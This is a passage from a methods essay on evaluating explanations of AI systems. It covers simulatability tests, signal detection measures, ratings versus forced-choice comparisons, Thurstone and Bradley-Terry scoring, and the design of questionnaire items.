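Asking about a different input avoids most of this leakage. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language models. When asked whether it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, explaining that for religious reasons people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

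Chen and colleagues studied explanations of a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. For each explanation, a language model wrote ten follow-up questions that the explanation seemed likely to settle. Three crowd workers then inferred how the explained model would answer each follow-up question, and the researchers compared these inferences with its actual answers.

Annotators disagreed about what they could predict from a model's explanation. In one case, the model's explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, since the model evidently compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

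Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to judge whether the original question, answer and explanation together logically imply an answer to the follow-up. Annotators had to stick to the explanation where it was relevant, even if it was wrong, and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will answer that pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about whether pigs can use chopsticks, so annotators would mark that question as unsettled and it would not count.

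This instruction makes answers more consistent but narrows what the test measures, because annotators report only what the text implies. A user trying to predict a system would use anything they know about it.

The study scored explanations on precision and generality. Precision is the share of settled follow-ups on which the model gave the answer the annotators had inferred. If an explanation settles six questions and the model answers five of them as expected, precision is 83 per cent. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of settled follow-ups, measured, for instance, by the words they share. A claim that humans do not eat meat settles more varied questions than a claim that Muslims do not eat pork, so it has higher generality. Both scores are needed because annotators can set questions aside, which means an explanation could have high precision while settling only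 near-copies of the original question.

Average precision on these yes-or-no questions was between 77 and 84 per cent, depending on the model and on whether it gave its reasons before or after its answer. Mayne and colleagues point out that the method measures accuracy only when people have seen an explanation. It cannot show how many of those answers people would have predicted without one.

Chen and colleagues checked whether their test could detect bad explanations. They took questions that the model had answered correctly and made it explain the answer it had not chosen. Precision was 38.2 per cent for these deliberately wrong explanations and 83.4 per cent for normal ones. Because 38.2 per cent is below 50 per cent, a reader who trusted the wrong explanations would have done better by guessing at random. The test can therefore detect an explanation that argues for the opposite answer.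 The check did not cover explanations that give the wrong reason for the right answer, which are harder to detect.

People also rated how plausible each explanation was, based on its factual correctness and logical coherence. Among the four explanations available for each question, the correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.01 to 0.02. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38, which gives a rough idea of the noise ceiling, the highest correlation one could expect given the random error in the ratings. Chen and colleagues conclude that noise cannot explain why plausibility and precision were almost uncorrelated.

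But that ceiling covers only the plausibility ratings. Precision scores are noisy too, since little more than half of the ten follow-ups were usually settled, leaving about six yes-or-no outcomes per explanation. If true precision is 80 per cent, a score from six outcomes has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A standard formula shows how random error weakens a correlation:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of plausibility × reliability of precision)

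If the two reliabilities are 0.38 and 0.2, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.14, well above what the study found, while a true correlation of 0.1 would appear as 0.03. The data are therefore evidence against a strong link between plausibility and precision, but they don't rule out a weak one.

### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing baseline by having participants predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions first without its explanation and then with it. The 28 participants were volunteers, all students and mostly regular users of language models. For each prediction, they had to choose yes or no and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

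The accuracy of people's predictions rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Each round had about 700 predictions, so the two-point gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth describe it as a modest improvement, but the rise in confidence is more striking. Some explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

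The type of follow-up question affected participants' accuracy far more than the explanation did. Before seeing any explanation, participants were right 82 per cent of the time when the follow-up changed a word of degree, such as "all" to "some", but only 36 per cent of the time when it reversed an assumption, such as by asking what would happen if a country had a president instead of a king. Explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +6 percentage points across the seven question types. The three types written by language models showed almost no gain, while the four that Hong and Roth designed on linguistic principles gained 2 to 6 points. These differences are uncertain because each round had only 100 predictions per type.

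Participants' written reasons help explain the pattern. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. If the follow-up was nearly a paraphrase of the original question, people already predicted the same answer before reading the explanation and had little to gain from it. If the follow-up introduced a condition that the explanation did not mention, they had to guess.

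Mayne and colleagues find further problems with the questions in earlier studies. Questions that change one detail at a time don't test how a model combines several factors. Random word insertions produce text that no user would write. Other questions test the wrong knowledge. For example, one explanation compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to support the model's answer that the hummingbird is heavier. The follow-up question was whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the reader needs to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. Mayne and colleagues instead use pairs of real records, such as two patients who differ in at most two respects.

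The answer key also needs care, because language models can answer the same question differently on different runs. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore warn against treating a single output as definitive. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. One model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The difference was large enough for the researchers to be confident that the renaming changed the model's behaviour.

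### When a language model does the predicting

Most of the recent evidence comes from studies in which language models take the place of human participants. Mayne and colleagues tested the explanations of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five models, some of them among the 18, to predict the answers. To compare models that were easy to predict with those that were hard, they divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

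normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised gain is the rise in prediction accuracy divided by the largest rise possible. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the normalised gain is 9/30, or 30 per cent. With the 18 models' explanations of their own answers, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and the normalised gain was 11 to 37 per cent. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors.

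Karvonen and colleagues studied a different kind of explanation, produced by three tools that describe a network's internal activity. They collected unexpected behaviours from a wide range of prompts and had a model predict whether a particular edit would change each one. None of the tools improved the model's predictions over reading the transcript alone. The tools' descriptions often included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other.

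Model simulators can also take shortcuts. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), models predicted a classifier's outputs on items of which it had labelled half correctly, as in Hase and Bansal's study. A simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. Simulators given only the task description and class names scored above 70 per cent on several data sets. They must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors on those data sets without any explanation, presumably because similar inputs are hard for different models. Adding explanations changed few predictions.

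Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" blocks this shortcut, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing which class each label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that did only this, and it beat every genuine method. They recommend including such a baseline, oversampling the classifier's errors and using several simulators.

Scoring rules can also create gains. Hong and Roth reported much larger improvements for models than for people, but the models could decline to guess, with each refusal counted as wrong, while the human participants had to answer every question. In one condition, where GPT-4 wrote both the step-by-step explanations and the follow-ups, a GPT-3.5 judge's overall accuracy rose from 47.6 to 80.7 per cent. However, the share of questions it answered also rose, from 57 to 91 per cent, and its accuracy on those questions rose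 only from 84.3 to 88.2 per cent. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from answering more questions.

A model simulator can screen thousands of explanations cheaply and show that a text contains information a capable reader could use, but it cannot show that people will notice this information, understand it or resist a persuasive detail. Evidence on how well models substitute for people is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another when all followed the entailment instruction. In Hong and Roth's freer task, the model judge and the participants gave the same yes-or-no prediction in only about 60 per cent of cases. Results also depend on the simulator. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations made weak simulators more accurate but strong ones less accurate. Researchers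 who want to know what people learn from an explanation therefore still need to test people.

### Could practice explain the gain?

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in their second round to the explanations, saying that nothing else changed, but participants had also had more practice. In the forward test they had studied the examples twice, and in both tests they were answering the same questions for the second time. They received no feedback, so they could not have memorised the right answers, but further thought alone might have helped.

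Practice should raise accuracy in every condition. The average change across the five methods and two data sets was about 3 points, so practice probably added no more than that, unless the explanations lowered accuracy. But subtracting even 3 points from each of the two significant results in the table would make both intervals include zero.

Reversing the order would not help, because people cannot forget an explanation before the round without it. Researchers can fix this by randomly assigning some participants to a second round that also has no explanations. If accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent with explanations and from 60 to 66 per cent without them, explanations account for 4 points of the 10-point gain and practice for 6. Hong and Roth's human study needs such a group too, because people may become more confident just from seeing a question again.

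### Correct predictions from a false account

A reader can also predict a system well from an explanation that is wrong about how the system works. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it adds numbers by carrying the 1 is false, but anyone who believed it would correctly predict that the model answers 95 to 36 plus 59.

An explanation may also help by making the task easier. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a model judge predicted other models' answers to questions about a passage. Reading the step-by-step reasoning of the model Llama improved the judge's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 percentage points, and its predictions of two other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama, and probably came from help in understanding the passage.

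Comparing a model's own explanations with another model's is a useful control. Mayne and colleagues also gave their predictors explanations from other models that had chosen the same answer. The model's own explanations consistently helped more, even when the other model was stronger, so they must have carried some information specific to that model.

Researchers can also choose inputs on which rival explanations disagree. Suppose a lender's system rejects applicants with low incomes, but the explanation given is that it rejects people from certain postcodes. If most people in those postcodes have low incomes, a reader will predict ordinary cases well. The reader's predictions will be wrong only for high-income applicants from those postcodes and low-income applicants from elsewhere. A failed prediction on such a case is strong evidence against the explanation as stated. Successful predictions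 still show only that the explanation describes the system's behaviour on the inputs tested, and are little evidence about the computation behind it.

### A case where ratings and performance agreed

Ratings are sometimes a reasonable guide to usefulness. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, asked 50 people to write directions to hidden treasure on 24 maps. A language model turned each text into a plan for a simulated player, and the researchers classed the directions as good, medium or bad based on the player's success.

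Another 50 people rated the directions for helpfulness, and 150 others, who could see only the area around them, used the directions to find the treasure. The good directions received the highest ratings and the bad ones the lowest. Paths were 3.65 steps shorter on average for each increase in quality level, so both measures ranked the three groups of directions in the same order.

Comparing the directions was easier than comparing most AI explanations would be, because the researchers had chosen directions that differed widely in quality. More importantly, the raters could see the whole map, so they could trace a route and check that it led to the treasure. Someone rating an explanation of an AI system can't make a similar check unless the study also shows how the system behaves on other inputs.

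## Should participants choose between explanations or rate them?

Many studies ask participants to judge the explanation itself, either by rating it alone or by choosing between it and others, rather than testing what they can predict. A participant can rate every explanation 6 out of 7 but cannot choose every option, so asking for a choice seems to rule out acquiescence, the tendency to approve of everything. Signal detection theory, a general account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, explains how choosing does this and which errors remain.

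### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a participant reads explanations one at a time and approves or rejects each one. Each explanation gives the participant an impression of how well it fits the system, which the theory treats as a number. Accurate explanations get higher numbers on average, but some inaccurate ones get higher numbers than some accurate ones, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The participant approves an explanation when its number exceeds a cut-off called the criterion.

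Approving an accurate explanation is a hit, and approving an inaccurate one is a false alarm. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas for sensitivity (d′) and for the position of the criterion (c):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) = 0, z(69%) = 0.5 and z(93%) = 1.5. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. A c of 0 means the rater leans neither way, and a negative c means the rater approves readily.

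Here are two raters with the same sensitivity:

| Rater | Approves accurate explanations | Approves inaccurate explanations | d′ | c | Correct when choosing between two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 76% |
| Acquiescent | 93% | 69% | 1 | −1 | 76% |

The acquiescent and neutral raters tell accurate explanations from inaccurate ones equally well, but the acquiescent rater would look better in a study with only accurate explanations. If half the explanations were inaccurate, the acquiescent rater would look worse, with 62 per cent of answers right against 69 per cent for the neutral rater. Stanislaw and Todorov mention a real case in which radiologists disagreed about the same X-rays partly because they used different criteria.

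A study that asks for approval therefore needs enough accurate and inaccurate explanations. If a participant approves every accurate explanation, the hit rate is 100 per cent and its z-score is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of explanations of each kind, before calculating the rates.

### What a choice removes

Now suppose the participant sees an accurate and an inaccurate explanation together and must say which is accurate. The participant picks the one that leaves the stronger impression, so no cut-off is involved. The difference between the two impressions averages d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two impressions add up. The accurate explanation therefore wins with this probability:

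proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ reverses z and turns a point on the bell curve back into a proportion. With d′ = 1, the result is Φ(0.71), or 76 per cent, for both raters in the table. The formula assumes that the two bell curves have the same spread and that the participant favours neither position.

Ratings can yield the same measure if the study includes explanations of known quality. Each point on the rating scale can serve as a cut-off, with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. Plotting these rates against each other gives a curve, and Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the area under it equals the proportion correct in a two-option choice. A simple way to estimate this area is to pair every accurate explanation with every inaccurate one and count how often the accurate one has the higher rating, with ties counting as half. If a participant rates three accurate explanations 7, 6 and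 5, and three inaccurate ones 6, 5 and 3, the accurate ones score 7 out of 9, or 78 per cent. The score would be the same if all six ratings were one point higher.

Asking participants to choose between explanations protects against acquiescence, but so do reverse-worded questionnaire items. Ratings of control explanations also let researchers measure leniency, not just remove it.

### What a choice leaves in place

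Asking participants to choose between two explanations removes the effect of leniency, but not the effect of a preference for fluent text. Suppose accuracy improves a participant's impression of an explanation by 1 standard deviation and fluent wording improves it by 1.5. If only the false explanation is fluent, the accurate one trails by 0.5, and both lenient and neutral participants choose it only Φ(−0.5/√2), or 36 per cent, of the time.

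Participants choose the accurate explanation 96 per cent of the time when it is the more fluent option, and 36 per cent when it is the less fluent one. A researcher who makes the accurate explanation more fluent in half of the pairs would see an average of 66 per cent. The average alone would hide the effect of fluency, but the gap between the two rates would show it. Matching the wording of the two options would avoid the problem, but it is harder to do.

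What participants are asked matters as much as whether they choose or rate. Suppose they see Claude 3.5 Haiku's own false account of how it adds numbers alongside the account that researchers traced. Asking which they prefer measures plausibility, since a preference can't be marked right or wrong. If they are instead asked which account describes how the model adds, there is a correct answer, so the score can show whether people recognise a faithful explanation. Some studies of single neurons use choice tasks with correct answers of this kind.

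Many rating studies also lack an answer key. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) collected 633,000 ratings in which 24 annotators judged explanations of image classifiers. One question asked whether the explanation was consistent with how the annotator would explain the predicted class. Asking annotators to choose between the same explanations would remove the effect of some rating more leniently than others, but their choices would still show only which explanation best matched their own ideas.

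### One heat map or four

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) used both formats to test visual explanations. They recruited 950 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each group of 50 one task with one explanation method. In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with an explanation of the system's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants would have to use the explanations.

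In the agreement task, participants believed about 60 per cent of wrong predictions on average. The table gives the results for photographs of birds, with d′ and c calculated from the published averages:

| Explanation method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM: heat map | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| BagNet: heat map | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | −0.44 |
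| ProtoPNet: matching image patches | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| ProtoTree: patches in a decision tree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | −0.37 |

Participants were lenient with all four methods, but the main problem was low sensitivity. With a d′ of 0.53, people would identify the right prediction in a two-option choice only 65 per cent of the time, and with 0.09 only 52 per cent. These values probably understate individual sensitivity somewhat, because averaging over people with different criteria tends to lower d′. Kim and colleagues describe the leniency as confirmation bias, but leniency isn't always a mistake. Someone who expects a system to be right most of the time has good reason to believe its predictions by default.

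In the distinction task, participants chose the correct class about 40 per cent of the time, while guessing would have given 25 per cent. But with GradCAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the system had been right and only 26.4 per cent when it had been wrong.

The low score on wrong predictions may not be a fault in the explanations, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should make the wrong bird look well supported. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which class they thought the system had predicted. With GradCAM explanations of wrong predictions, participants answered correctly 53.6 per cent of the time, about twice the rate at which they identified the correct class. They thus learned something about the system from the heat maps, but not about the bird. A researcher who used only the distinction task would have concluded that the heat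 maps were useless on these photographs.

### Did ranking reveal a difference or create one?

In HIVE, both formats had an answer key. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings and rankings without one. It asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters who needed a headline. Participants saw 11 responses to an article snippet, most from GPT-3.5, with different kinds of explanation or none. For each response, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with three statements, including "I trust this assistant". They then ranked the responses by trustworthiness within three small groups, and repeated the procedure with a second article. The researchers made some of the explanations false by telling the model to invent a reason.

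The ratings showed no significant differences between the kinds of response (p = 0.60 for trust, 0.86 for making sense and 0.92 for usefulness). Most people somewhat or strongly agreed with every statement about every response. The rankings differed in most comparisons (p < 0.000001). People ranked false explanations below the other responses that gave reasons, but in one group they still ranked a false explanation above a response that only claimed to have thought deeply.

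A ranking form that does not allow ties forces people to choose even when they see no difference. But these forced guesses should be random and cancel out over many people, and Sharma and colleagues randomised the order of the responses, so a habit of favouring the first one could not produce a consistent winner. With 99 people ranking twice, p-values this small imply that one kind of response won roughly two thirds of comparisons or more. The ranking task also did not always produce a clear winner, since placing the explanation before or after the headline made no significant difference in one of the groups (p = 0.53).

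The rankings therefore reflect real preferences, but it is harder to judge how strong those preferences are. An explanation that everybody finds very slightly better wins every time, just as a far better one would. In the simple model above, winning two thirds of the time corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The ratings should have detected a gap of that size, so participants probably did more than report the same impressions in another form. The ratings may have bunched together near the top of the scale, or seeing the responses side by side may have helped people notice flaws they had overlooked.

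The rankings also do not show that people recognised the false explanations as false. Sharma and colleagues did not independently check that the explanations they treated as genuine were true of the model. Some of the false explanations referred to unrelated headlines, and participants named irrelevant information as a reason for distrust, so they may just have ranked the odd-looking explanations last.

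Researchers can include pairs that differ only in trivial wording to test whether participants invent differences between explanations. If participants can also answer "no difference", how often they do so for these pairs shows how willing they are to use that option. Researchers can also ask how much better the chosen explanation is, to distinguish a strong preference from a tie-break.

### Turning choices into scores

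A set of choices gives a win rate for each pair of explanations, and a statistical model can turn these rates into one score per explanation. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, describe the two most common models. Let w be the quality of an explanation and σ the amount of noise in a comparison. The probability that A beats B is then:

Thurstone: Φ[(w_A − w_B)/σ]

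Bradley-Terry: 1 / (1 + exp[−(w_A − w_B)/σ])

Thurstone's model assumes the noise follows a bell curve. With σ = √2 and quality measured in standard deviations of a single impression, the model is the same as the two-option formula from signal detection theory. The Bradley-Terry model uses a slightly different curve that makes the calculations easier.

Suppose 70 of 100 participants choose explanation A over B, and 70 of 100 choose B over C. With σ = 1, the models give these results:

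| | Thurstone | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Gap between B and C | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Gap between A and C | 1.05 | 1.69 |
| Predicted share choosing A over C | 85.3% | 84.5% |

The predictions are nearly identical, although the scores are on different scales. A study can therefore rank many explanations without asking about every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them all. It should still ask about some of the pairs the model can predict, to check those predictions. If only 55 of 100 people choose A over C, a single scale of quality does not fit, perhaps because people judge some pairs by clarity and others by detail.

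In most studies of explanations, participants should compare only explanations of the same output. A researcher with four explanation methods would therefore have participants compare the six possible pairs on each input, then combine the results across inputs to score the methods.

### What each judgement costs

A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, while a rating can take many values. But people may compare more accurately than they score. Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers who either compared items or gave each one a number. For distances between cities, the workers' numbers implied the wrong order for a pair 46 per cent of the time, while direct comparisons were wrong 17 per cent of the time. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 18 and 6 per cent.

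The task most like judging explanations was judging advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance. There were no right answers, so Shah and colleagues measured how often workers contradicted one another. They did so 31 per cent of the time when scoring taglines and 29 per cent when comparing them. Comparison had a large advantage for physical quantities but hardly any for short texts. It was faster than scoring in all seven experiments, and for taglines the median time was 251 seconds instead of 342, though workers also give fewer answers when questions are put in pairs.

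If a participant compares two explanations of similar quality by privately rating both and reporting which came out higher, the comparison carries 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the information about the difference that the two ratings would have given. To be worth using, a comparison must therefore take at least 36 per cent less time than the two ratings, or have noise with a standard deviation at least 20 per cent lower. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that when the study is large enough, the better format depends on the noise in each format and the range of qualities, not on the number of items or judgements. It recommends measuring the noise in a pilot study with items whose answers the researchers know.

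Recent studies comparing the two formats come from other fields. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs in their category on the same qualities. Experts' rankings agreed more when based on comparisons (0.795) than on ratings (0.697), on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

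The comparisons produced more agreement than the ratings, but they took 108 hours and the ratings took 7. A ranking from one expert's comparisons took about 7 hours on average and had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. A ranking from three experts' ratings took about 1.4 hours in total and had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. The two correlations use different reference rankings, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that adding raters took less expert time than switching to comparisons as a way to get a stable ranking. The experts also knew the paintings by the time they compared them, which may have helped the comparisons.

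Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, found a smaller benefit from choosing. Professional translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or simply said which of two was better. This table shows their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement:

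| Languages | Errors in one translation | Errors in two, side by side | Choice without marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Simply choosing the better of two translations cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time, but barely improved agreement. Seeing the two translations together helped more when translators also had to mark the errors. When the same error occurred in two Chinese-to-English translations, they marked the same words in both 68 per cent of the time if they saw the translations together, and 27 per cent if they saw them separately. Song and colleagues had collected the separate judgements a year earlier, so the time gap may explain part of the difference. For studies of explanations, the result suggests asking participants to mark the claim they think is false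 before they choose.

High agreement can also come from easy pairs. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people judged which of two captions fitted an image better. Any two people agreed 95 per cent of the time on average, partly because many pairs combined a very good caption with a very bad one.

### Position, ties and circles

Choices have their own bias, a preference for one position. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* reviews several kinds of bias found in two-option tests of perception. Suppose a rater with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 picks the left-hand explanation 70 per cent of the time when both are equally good. The rater will be right 89 per cent of the time when the accurate explanation is on the left and 57 per cent when it is on the right. Performance in the favoured position therefore overstates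 sensitivity, as *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* points out.

Putting the accurate explanation on each side equally often gives an average of 73 per cent, slightly below the unbiased 76. Researchers can recover the true sensitivity by analysing the two sides separately:

d′ = [z(proportion correct on left) + z(proportion correct on right)] / √2

In this example, the formula gives (1.23 + 0.18)/√2, or about 1. Zhao and colleagues report that their experts chose the first painting in 53 to 70 per cent of comparisons. The experts could have preferred that position, or the better painting may have come first more often. Randomising the positions separately for each participant would have distinguished these two possibilities.

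The same experts differed widely in their use of ties, from none at all to 26 per cent of pairs. Willingness to declare a tie is itself a kind of criterion, so allowing ties brings back a difference between raters that forced choice was supposed to remove. In a test with an answer key, it is better to forbid them, because a guess costs nothing and a weak impression may still be right. For preferences, a tie is useful information. Zhao and colleagues fitted an extension of the Bradley-Terry model with a parameter ν for ties:

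P(tie) = ν√(ab) / [a + b + ν√(ab)], where a = exp(w_A) and b = exp(w_B)

If the explanations are equally good and ν = 0.5, the model predicts a tie 20 per cent of the time and a win for each explanation 40 per cent of the time. Ties become rarer as the gap in quality grows.

Choices can also go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Someone who chose at random without ties would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three. Zhao and colleagues' experts did so in 0.1 to 4.5 per cent of sets. A high rate for one participant suggests carelessness. If many participants produce the same circle, they are probably judging different pairs by different standards, and a single ranking would misrepresent their choices.

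### Best of a bad set

Choices show which explanation is better but not whether any of them is good. If four explanation methods are all unfaithful, one of them will still come first. Scores estimated from choices with a Thurstone or Bradley-Terry model have the same limitation, because adding 10 to every score leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues restored the missing level with anchors, which were paintings whose ratings the experts mostly agreed on. They tied the comparison scores to the anchors' ratings on the 1-to-5 scale. The results of two scoring methods then differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without anchors. In a study of faithfulness, control explanations can be better anchors, because their quality is established by a check on the system and not by raters' opinions. If a new method's explanations beat its rivals' but lose to accurate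 controls and do no better than false ones, ranking first is little evidence that they are faithful.

Best-worst scaling collects more comparisons per screen than a choice between two explanations. The participant sees, say, four explanations and picks the best and the worst. If these are A and D, the answer settles five of the six pairs, leaving B against C open. A simple score for each explanation is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. The format suits short descriptions, but reading four long explanations may take more time than the extra pairs save. As with other choice formats, an explanation's position and fluency can affect the answers, and the scores are only relative, so they don't show whether any explanation is good.

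### Matching the format to the question

People who use an AI system usually see one explanation and have to decide whether to believe it. Sharma and colleagues point out that users' reactions will probably resemble the ratings more than the rankings. A study of whether false explanations mislead users must therefore measure how readily people approve them, which a forced choice cannot do. A forced choice is better for testing whether people can tell true explanations from false ones at all.

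| Question | Suitable format | What the study needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can people recognise an accurate explanation? | Forced choice between two, without ties | One accurate and one false explanation, with positions randomised and wording matched or balanced |
| Will people believe a false explanation when they see it alone? | Approval or rating of single explanations | Accurate and false controls, with d′ and c reported separately |
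| Which explanation do people like best? | Choice with ties allowed, or best-worst scaling | Several explanations of the same output |
| Is an explanation good enough for a given use? | Rating | Clear descriptions of each point on the scale, and controls to compare with |
| Does an explanation tell people what the system will do? | Choice between possible outputs | The system's recorded output, and a group that sees no explanation |

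A study that uses both formats with the same participants should collect the ratings first. If people compare two explanations first, what they notice may affect their later ratings, which would then no longer show how they judge an explanation on its own.

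## How should a rating questionnaire be built and checked?

Only users can report whether they are satisfied with an explanation or feel that they understand the system. Prediction tests and choices between two explanations do not measure how satisfied they are. A questionnaire can, as long as the answers depend on users' opinions and not on how they fill in forms. Researchers usually write several items about one construct and average the answers so that random errors partly cancel.

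### From a definition to a set of items

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues built the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), and researchers still use it. For example, participants in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) answered a version of all eight items.

The first step is to define the construct. Hoffman and colleagues defined explanation satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system. They then wrote nine draft items about attributes such as completeness, detail and usefulness. Two of the items concern how to use the system and how accurate it is. These go beyond the definition, because a person could feel that they understand a system from an explanation that covers neither.

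Next, experts judge whether the items fit the construct. At a meeting of XAI researchers, 35 practitioners marked each draft item as essential, useful or unnecessary. The content validity ratio turns such verdicts into a number:

content validity ratio = 2 × (share of favourable verdicts) − 1

The ratio normally counts only "essential" as favourable, but Hoffman and colleagues also counted "useful". Even so, two of the four groups they report averaged 0.43 (about 72 per cent favourable verdicts), below the benchmark of 0.50 that they cite.

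Interviews then show whether ordinary participants read the items as intended. For *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked crowd workers to restate each draft item in their own words and explain their answers. Some described a neutral opinion but had picked 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4. The researchers therefore labelled every point on the scale in words.

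A known-groups test checks whether scores differ between groups that should score differently. Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that was not significant at the 5 per cent level. The published scale has eight items scored from 1 to 5, so the highest possible total is 40 and these averages cannot have come from it. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors, so the test shows at most that the scale detects obvious flaws. This evidence is too weak to support Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion that the scale is valid.

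Many researchers skip these steps. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), studies often measure trust with custom questions, so it is uncertain whether they measured trust at all.

### Reverse-worded items

All eight published satisfaction items are worded positively. Participants rate how far they agree, for example, that the explanation is satisfying, seems complete or has sufficient detail. Researchers therefore can't tell from the answers whether a participant is satisfied or just tends to agree with any statement.

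One draft item was negative, stating that the explanation contained irrelevant details. Hoffman and colleagues dropped it because many practitioners found it confusing. But the practitioners were judging whether the item was essential for measuring satisfaction, which is an odd question to ask about an item that describes a fault. Users rating an actual explanation might not have found it confusing. The later version of the scale, in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), has seven items, again all positive.

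A balanced scale has as many reverse-worded items as positive ones. If answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the researcher scores a reverse-worded item as 6 minus the answer.

| Item | Anna's answer | Anna's score | Ben's answer | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand why the system gave this answer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The explanation covers what I wanted to know | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
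| I am still unsure why the system gave this answer | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| The explanation leaves out something I wanted to know | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Mean** | 3 | **4** | 4 | **3** |

On the first two items alone, Anna and Ben look equally satisfied. All four together show that Ben is neutral and tends to agree. If S is satisfaction and A is the number of points that acquiescence adds to every answer, then:

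score on a positive item = S + A

score on a reverse-worded item = 6 − (6 − S + A) = S − A

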